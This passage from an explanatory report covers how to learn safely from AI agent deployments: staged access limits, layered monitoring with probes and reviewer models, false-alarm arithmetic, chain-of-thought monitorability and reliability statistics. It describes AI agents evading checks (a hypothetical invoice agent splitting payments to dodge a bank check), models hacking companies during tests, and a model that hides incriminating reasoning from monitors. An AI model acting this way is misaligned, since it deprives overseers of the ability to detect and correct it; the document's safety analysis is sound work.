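### What tight limits hide

The tighter any kind of limit is, the less a trial shows about how the system would behave without it. For example, an agent trained offline on stored web pages can't make a real payment or send a real message, so its training doesn't show what it would do when its clicks have real effects.

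Suppose a company is testing an agent to pay its 1,000 supplier invoices a month and is considering three levels of access for it. At the lowest, the agent recommends payments, and a clerk checks and makes them. At the middle level, it pays the 300 invoices under $500 itself, and the bank caps its spending at $5,000 a day. At the highest, it pays every invoice from an account holding $400,000.

The agent has two faults that nobody knows about. For one in every 200 payments, it pays twice because the bank is slow to confirm. The bank requires an extra check on payments above $10,000, which applies to 100 invoices a month. For one in every 200 of these invoices, the agent avoids the check by splitting the payment into smaller ones.

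| Level of access | Most that one day's errors can cost | Chance that a month reveals the double payments | Chance that a month reveals the splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends payments | The clerk's time | 0% | 0% |
| Pays invoices under $500 | $5,000 | 78% | 0% |
| Pays every invoice | $400,000 | 99% | 39% |

The middle level is a good trade-off for finding the double payments. A second month there raises the chance of seeing one to 95 per cent without raising the daily cap, so the company can wait instead of widening access. Waiting won't reveal the splitting, because the agent never meets the check at the middle level and so has no reason to split. The splitting is also the more worrying fault, since it gets around a safeguard.

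The company could look for the fault without jumping to the highest level by letting the agent pay one large invoice each working day from an account that holds only the amount due. This exposes the agent to the check and caps the loss at one invoice, but with about 20 such payments a month, the chance of seeing the fault is only about 10 per cent. The company can choose which limit to relax, but to get the information it must still put more money at risk or wait longer.

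### How limits fail

Limits can be weaker than the people who set them believe. If nobody has seriously tried to break a limit from the inside, the people relying on it don't know how strong it is. An effect outside the boundary is an obvious sign of weakness, but by then the harm may be done. An earlier sign is that the system has more permissions than its tasks require. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the Hugging Face incident the company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, meaning access that an account holds even when no task needs it. It also redesigned its network controls so that breaking one component should not be enough to reach the internet.

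People also make exceptions for convenience. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Codex users who tire of approval requests switch to Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no rules. A very strict default can therefore leave a company less protected than a looser one that people keep switched on. Signs of this problem are a growing share of work done in the unrestricted mode, or temporary exceptions that nobody ends. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that Auto-review mode accounted for most of its internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed. That is encouraging, but any of the remaining use that ran with full access is still a risk.

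Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Companies may also overlook these risks, treating internal use as safe because no customer is involved. A sign of this is a safeguard that runs on the public version of a model but not on the version staff use.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, argue that this is already happening. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing at which Chan told journalists that models inside the labs often have not had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He said this was potentially a factor in recent incidents, but did not name one. He also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release do not represent how people use the models.

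OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Both are leading developers, but these two cases don't show how common it is to test models without such safeguards, because the public mostly hears about the tests that go wrong.

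OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it left safeguards off to test the full extent of the models' cyber abilities. Refusals would have hidden some of those abilities. This justifies removing the blocking layer for the test, but not weak monitoring, because monitoring doesn't interfere with what the testers want to see. With the blocking layer gone, the isolation and monitoring should have been stronger than usual.

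OpenAI has since changed several of these practices. Before August, it did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations, as well as internal Codex use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. It also requires employees to use Auto-review in Codex by default.

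In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its safeguards, initially during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to work against their developers during internal use and whether anyone would notice. Anthropic has also promised a programme of embedded evaluators.

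Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, considers the OpenAI assessors' access too narrow. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to Slack matters because staff are likely to arrange informal exceptions there, which an assessor who sees only the written rules could miss.

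## Monitoring what the system does

Limits on access keep an early mistake small, but people learn from a mistake only if they notice it. They can look for mistakes in an agent's outputs, actions, and written reasoning, and in the numbers the model computes as it works.

### What people can observe

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent outputs new code and a message that the test now passes. Outputs are easy to check, and most users see nothing else. But the message would also be true if the agent had made the test easier instead of repairing the program.

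A log of the agent's actions, including the commands it runs, the files it changes and the connections it opens, would show whether it edited the test file. Logs are fairly reliable evidence because software outside the model records them, but they give little indication of why the agent acted. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to change a test, and the log entry looks the same whether or not the agent had one. An entry also appears only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action itself does the harm.

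A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, can reveal what it intends to do. If an agent writes that a real fix looks hard and that it will loosen the test instead, a monitor can stop it before it edits anything. But a model may not write down everything that influences its actions, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

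Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. People cannot read them directly, so developers train probes, which are small classifiers that learn to recognise a pattern from examples, such as activations recorded while a model was deceiving someone. A probe does not depend on what the model writes, but it works best on patterns that resemble its examples. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, an article on the Spanish-language technology news site Diario TI.

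### From people to models and back

One engineer can read everything a single agent does in a morning, but nobody can do that for thousands of agents. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) describes how the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. At one minute each, the messages and files alone would have taken 24 people working full time for all six days. The team instead relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that they did not believe this agent had deceived them but had no way to confirm it.

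Developers therefore have a second model read most of the material and pass on a small part of it to people. OpenAI described its version on 29 October 2026, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI set out the steps:

1. Probes screen the model's activations. OpenAI sets them to flag as much as possible, at the price of false alarms, and also passes on a random 5 per cent of what they do not flag.
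2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
3. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the agent's full history. It can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network logs before it decides whether to alert a person.

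This approach uses a little computing on each of very many runs and a lot on a few. The most sensitive activity, including frontier reinforcement learning runs and staff use of Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing during development.

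People are involved again at the end because someone has to decide whether to stop the work, and because a reviewer model may share the weaknesses of the model it reviews. It is hard to establish how many cases a reviewer model misses. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, a second-hand account, an earlier OpenAI monitor for coding agents flagged every interaction that staff had reported through formal channels, and some others. That is a good result, but the comparison leaves out anything that both the staff and the monitor missed.

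### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day, it raises about 5,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 835 hours a day, the full working day of about 104 people.

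The monitor correctly clears 99.5 per cent of harmless runs, yet 99.8 per cent of its alarms are false because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one. A reviewer who checks 48 alarms a day will see a real one about every 11 working days. By then, the reviewer will have seen about 500 false alarms and learned to expect the next one to be false too.

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

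| Case | Alarms a day | Harmful runs caught | Harmful runs missed | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5,010 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 104 |
| Monitor catches 99% of harmful runs | 5,010 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 104 |
| Monitor wrongly flags 0.05% | 510 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 100 runs are harmful | 5,095 | 95 | 5 | 106 |
| Ten times as many runs of both kinds | 50,095 | 95 | 5 | 1,044 |
| Two minutes for each alarm | 5,010 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 21 |
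| A second model filters the alarms | 108 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2 |

The number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on false alarms from harmless runs. If harmful runs became ten times as common, only two more reviewers would be needed, although each alarm would be about ten times as likely to be real. Cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of ten would remove nine-tenths of the work. In practice, making a monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms usually means that it also catches fewer harmful runs.

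In the last row, a second model reads all 5,010 alarms, keeps 80 per cent of the real ones and dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones. This cuts the number of people needed from 104 to two, which explains why developers put several automated stages before the human one. However, the system then misses 2.4 harmful runs a day instead of 0.5.

A real developer would know some of these numbers much better than others. Reviewers can count false alarms because they see each one, but they cannot count the harmful runs that never set off an alarm. Developers can estimate the catch rate by staging harmful runs, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. They can also look for misses in a random sample like OpenAI's. In the original example, a 5 per cent sample of the unflagged runs would send almost 50,000 more runs a day to the next model, and would include a missed harmful run about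 once every 40 days. Sampling would expose a common fault within hours, but a rare one only after months.

### How much people can review

The example assumes that a reviewer gives the last alarm of the day the same ten minutes as the first. Code review at software companies provides some evidence on whether people keep that up. Programmers have long reviewed one another's pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

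*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level of early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

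People kept up by reviewing a smaller share of the work. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. By those figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while approving twice as many without comment.

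None of this showed up in the usual measures of quality. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage, because both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

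The study provides even less evidence about safety. Acceptance rates mean little once reviewers have become more lenient, and people only undo a change after noticing something wrong with it. The data set is also too small to detect rare harm. If ten in a million changes were harmful, its 196,212 pull requests would contain about two. The study does show that people at a well-funded company, who had good reason to review carefully, did less reviewing per change as AI produced more.

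Evidence from other projects also suggests that human review of code is often limited, though the findings are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers 224 organisations that develop AI and finds that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not AI wrote the changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that, in the open-source projects it examines, 79 per cent of merged pull requests that people made with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that a typical project merges almost nothing without review. Part of the difference may arise because it calculates a rate for each project before comparing them, which prevents a few busy projects from dominating the result.

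The same paper finds that projects which skip some reviews seem to decide what to review by perceived risk. They merged 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes. This is sensible if people know which changes are risky. But an agent might weaken a test to make its own work pass, and that change would be more likely to escape review than a bug fix.

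### Monitorability

Reviewers can work only with what a model reveals. Monitorability is how reliably an observer can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's example, a model that cheats is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat.

Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought can be unfaithful in many details and still reveal a bad plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates the two and tests whether a human could follow the reasoning. It treats the result as a lower bound on monitorability, since an AI monitor may understand text that a person cannot. It leaves other tests to catch some failures, such as a model planning a safe answer and then giving a harmful one.

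A more direct way to measure monitorability is to give a monitor records of runs in which the tester already knows whether the model misbehaved, and count how often the monitor is right. Repeating the test without the chain of thought shows how much the reasoning helps. If a monitor catches 60 per cent of misbehaviour from actions alone and 90 per cent when it also sees the reasoning, the reasoning adds 30 percentage points. If the second figure falls to 65 per cent for a later model while the first stays the same, the reasoning has become nearly useless to the monitor, even if it still reads clearly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that this kind of monitoring depends on, and a shrinking gap between the two figures is one of the warning signs.

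A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still omit the part that a monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of necessity. It tests the lowest three by intervening in models' reasoning on hard prediction tasks, and reports monitoring failures at all three. These results weaken an argument that has reassured many researchers, which is that a model must reason in writing to do anything difficult, so a difficult harmful plan has to appear in its written reasoning.

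GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly monitorability can change. OpenAI's earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company's technical documentation calls the fall in monitorability "substantial" (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*) and reports it across most output lengths.

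The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the same documentation on two kinds of test that OpenAI ran. Testers left the model's signals alone in one kind and encouraged it to avoid detection in the other. Astra became harder to monitor on OpenAI's standard tests, but OpenAI says its findings that the model can escape its monitors come largely from tests in which it was told to. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and takes this to mean that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The results from Bürger and colleagues are a reason not to rely heavily on that interpretation.

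OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags indicate less misbehaviour if the monitor catches the same share of it in both models. But if each model misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90 cases from Sol and only 45 from Astra, Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving just as often. The drop in monitorability does not mean that this happened, but it makes the count harder to interpret.

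### Why training can make reasoning less informative

Training against a monitor that reads the chain of thought has the same weakness as training against a test for deception. If a developer lowers a model's score whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing down its plans.

One response is to use the chain of thought only as evidence and never to score it. This is hard because training can still put indirect pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI, for example, uses what its monitors find to improve the alignment of its models. If developers mostly correct faults that appear in the reasoning, the faults that remain will tend to be ones that do not appear there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) listed as open questions which kinds of training pressure make models less monitorable, and whether knowing that someone is reading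 has the same effect.

A model's design also affects how easily its reasoning can be monitored. The 2025 paper warned that some designs do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, where there is no text to read, even without any training pressure. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same parts of the network repeatedly before producing the next word. They worried less that the technique had obscured Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would copy it and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A related proposal would tie limits on capability to monitorability.

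### Whether detection lags behind containment

Ritika Verma, an analyst at the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. On this view, the new barriers are only as effective as the monitoring that supports them, because people cannot contain or control what they cannot see.

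OpenAI had responded to this kind of criticism a few weeks earlier, saying that it had greatly widened its monitoring. Diario TI reports that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the July evaluations from which the Hugging Face attack began. By November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal one where a model uses tools. For Astra, it extended the monitoring to all tool use by outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power.

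This answers part of Verma's argument, since July's failure was a gap in coverage that OpenAI has largely closed. But coverage means only that a monitor checks a run. Manheim and Homewood's measure multiplies coverage by the detection rate, so doubling coverage gains nothing if a new model halves the detection rate. OpenAI reports wider coverage and lower monitorability in the same year, so outsiders cannot tell from coverage alone whether it now detects more.

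Independent checks are at an early stage. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of the monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the expansion. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their summary in October. METR will now assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's findings should be better evidence of how well the monitoring detects problems than any coverage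 figure.

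## Working out how much a clean record proves

If an agent completes 3,000 tasks and good monitoring finds no serious failure, it may still have a failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks. But people can work out which failure rates would make such a record unlikely, provided the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails at each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, it succeeds at n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance.

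Statisticians often treat 5 per cent as the point at which luck stops being a plausible explanation. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. The 3,000 clean tasks support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and a claim of 1 in a million would need 3 million clean tasks. The software company's 400 clean proposals support only a claim of about 1 in 133.

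One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 tasks instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. It can't discard the failure and restart the count for the same system. If it fixes the cause, it has a new system, which needs its own record.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 per cent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the agent is good enough. If a company tests 100 agents that all fail slightly more than once in 1,000 tasks, about five of them will still get through 3,000 tasks without a failure.

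A company that runs thousands of copies of an agent may need an error rate much lower than 1 in 1,000, because each copy adds its own errors.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Safety engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and that figure covers only one of the many critical systems on each aircraft.

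In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long it would take to test for a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

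Engineers can fix faults as they find them and project the improvement forward, but showing that a program meets the standard this way can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli try it with data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the ones left are rare and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the system.

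Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams would write separate versions of a program and the computer would use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a true joint failure rate of one in 10 million hours, a thousand times higher. A test lasting 100 years would probably still see no joint failure, and the engineers would conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. A developer who tests several AI safeguards separately and multiplies their miss rates has the same problem.

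Fast testing helps more. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers would need only 16 days to test a system that receives one input a month in use, if each test input takes a tenth of a second. They considered this irrelevant to flight control, but developers can run thousands of copies of an AI agent through simulated tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible, but argue that the main doubt is then whether the test set-up is realistic and detects wrong answers. For example, three million simulated tasks would not reveal a failure that only a real bank's slow response would trigger.

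They also reject a claim others had attributed to them, that testing has a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. Their 1993 paper suggests designing the surroundings so that nobody needs an ultra-reliable computer. British nuclear guidance did this by never assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. Restricting access does the same for AI. If an error can cost at most the amount of one invoice, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough, which a company can test for.

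### How long a clean run is likely to last

A manager may care less about the failure rate than about how long the agent will keep working without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of at least t more failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the clean run has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again.

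The formula works for tasks too, as long as failures are rare. After 3,000 clean tasks, the next 3,000 have an even chance of being clean, and the next 30,000 have about a 9 per cent chance. A company that uses a clean trial to justify running the agent at ten times the scale will therefore probably see at least one failure.

### The driverless-car comparison

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, ask how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

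Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer, because the test has to distinguish between two low rates. The last column of the table assumes that the cars are 20 per cent safer and that the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show they are 20% better |
|---|---|---|
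| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving before release.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven nearly the first distance in the table. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same areas and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure means about three such crashes where about 58 would be expected at human rates. That difference is far too large to put down to luck, and large enough that Waymo did not need billions of miles to show it.

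Even so, Waymo says it has not driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths alone, and does not report them separately. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little or no snow. It pools data from every software release, so it describes a series of systems more than the current one. Remote staff also advise the cars in unusual situations, so the results partly reflect their advice. Waymo itself publishes the comparison, but outsiders can check it against crash reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator.

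The record also came too late to justify the first driverless trips. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether a release is ready, and uses the crash record to check that process afterwards. A company using AI agents is in a harder position, because few office tasks have records of human error comparable to police crash data.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three counts independent trials, and a large number of tasks may amount to only a few of these. Suppose the 3,000 tasks are 60 tasks in 50 nearly identical versions each, and the agent gets either all 50 versions of a task right or all 50 wrong. The company then has only 60 independent trials, which support a failure rate of at most 1 in 20. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) handles a related kind of dependence, in which a failure on one run changes the chance of failure on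 the next. It adds that chance to the calculation as a second unknown and lets an assessor state how confident they are that failures come in clusters.

A change in the work can matter even more. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 routine tasks but once in 100 tasks that involve deleting data, and only 30 of its 3,000 trial tasks involve deletion. It has a 55 per cent chance of finishing the trial without a failure. If deletions then become half its work, it will fail about once in 200 tasks, five times the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the clean record seemed to support. The company could have seen the danger by applying the rule to each kind of task separately, since 30 clean deletions support a limit of only 1 in 10 for the failure rate on deletions.

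In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini as saying that Kalra and Paddock's method assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knows how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. For example, an operating system can be dependable at one site but troublesome at the next.

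The calculation also fails when the model is replaced. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they use the same version of the software. An AI supplier may replace a model before its customers have collected 3,000 tasks. Customers can instead use the record of the supplier's earlier models, but that record is usually short. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts and nothing was known about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models in a row, the probability that the sixth is good would be six in seven, assuming it resembles the others.

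Finally, a record may be clean because nobody noticed the failures. If reviewers notice a share d of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n·d). For 3,000 clean tasks, the bound is 1 in 500 if reviewers catch half of all failures and 1 in 200 if they catch a fifth. If they cannot recognise some type of failure, d is zero for that type and the record contains no evidence about it, however long it gets. Missed failures are often the hardest problem to correct for, because a company that knows n exactly may only be guessing at d.

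### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three doesn't account for anything people knew before the trial. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates the prior as results come in. But hardly anyone can supply a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) starts more realistically, with an engineer who is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 but has no view on how that confidence is spread across the rates below that.

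Conservative Bayesian inference needs only this statement from the engineer. It considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer, so the engineer cannot get a reassuring result from a detail they never had evidence for.

Suppose a company wants 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Earlier tests and code checks have left its engineers 80 per cent confident that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts that 80 per cent exactly at 1 in 10,000, and the other 20 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad agent is most likely to produce a clean record. After n clean tasks, the company's confidence is at least

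0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

After 1,730 tasks, the better agent would have had an 84 per cent chance of a clean record and the worse one an 18 per cent chance. Multiplying each chance by the prior confidence in that agent gives 0.673 and 0.035, and 0.673 is 95 per cent of the total. Because of the earlier evidence, the company needed over 1,200 fewer tasks.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
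|---|---|
| 20% | 4,810 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |

With a weak prior, this method requires more evidence than the rule of three. The prior must also set a stricter limit on the rate than the final claim does. If the engineers had been 80 per cent confident only that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the least favourable prior would put the good agents just below that rate and the bad agents just above it. Their records would then look the same, and no number of clean tasks would raise the guaranteed confidence above 80 per cent.

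People can choose a prior to suit the answer they want. If engineers claimed a prior of 80 per cent when the evidence justified only 50, they would be 95 per cent confident after 1,730 clean tasks, when they should be 83 per cent confident. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis. They show that to reach a median of a million hours to failure after testing for a thousand, an observer essentially has to believe in the million hours already. Developers often have little basis for a strong prior about an AI model, because they cannot inspect a trained model as they would a bridge design. The method is most useful when the prior is moderate and rests on separate evidence, such as tests that a different team ran on different tasks.

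Researchers have extended the approach to suit systems under trial. The 2020 paper allows for some failures in the record, because cars have minor crashes, whereas earlier versions dealt with systems such as nuclear shutdown equipment, where any failure is serious. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator deploys cars in stages and calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance that they will complete a limited period ahead without failure. Each clean period raises the bound for the next. Other work lets assessors keep using evidence from before a software change if they can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is reasonable for a small repair to ordinary code but much harder to defend for a retrained model, whose behaviour may have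 changed anywhere.

### Near misses and minor failures

People can learn faster by counting events that are more common than disasters. In Kalra and Paddock's table, showing that driverless cars match human drivers takes 3.9 million miles for injuries and 275 million for deaths, because reported injuries are about 70 times as common. For an AI agent, a minor failure might be deleting the wrong file when someone can easily restore it, and a near miss might be a harmful command that a permission check blocked. Developers of driverless cars already study near misses by working out what a car would have done if its safety driver had not taken over.

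Suppose an agent has six near misses in 3,000 tasks, and past experience suggests that one near miss in 50 would become a serious failure without the safeguard. That implies one serious failure in 25,000 tasks without the safeguard. Showing directly that the rate is no higher than this would take 75,000 clean tasks. Counting near misses takes far fewer tasks, but the estimate depends on the 1 in 50 figure, which comes from some other system or some earlier period.

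Waymo's data show how much such a ratio can differ between human drivers and an automated system. Among human drivers in its comparison, there is roughly one crash with a serious injury or death for every 18 crashes with any injury. For Waymo's cars the ratio is about one in 60, though this is a rough figure because it is based on only three serious crashes. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones. Here the method would have overestimated the danger, but for another system it could underestimate it.

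The ratio changed partly because different crashes have different causes. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer in front-to-rear collisions. Minor failures predict severe ones only to the extent that the same faults produce both. The invoice agent's double payments and split payments had separate causes, so the company could have eliminated the double payments without learning anything about the split ones.

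Counting near misses is therefore better for revealing danger than for ruling it out. If an agent repeatedly tries to get around a permission check, engineers have good reason to expect a serious failure when the check is gone. If it never tries, they have learned about only one route to failure. They can check how many past serious failures followed smaller ones with the same cause, and trust the count more where most did.

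Engineers can also recreate severe cases rather than wait for them. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crashes people have, but a driverless car, like an AI agent, may also fail in ways that no person does, and records of human accidents won't include those failures.

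## Allowing for a system that behaves well only while the stakes are low

An agent that behaves well to gain more access would have an excellent record. It would fail only later, in situations the record does not cover, so no one could detect the danger by calculating from its past failures. Economists worked out the logic of this problem for people decades ago.

### The enemy who behaves like a friend

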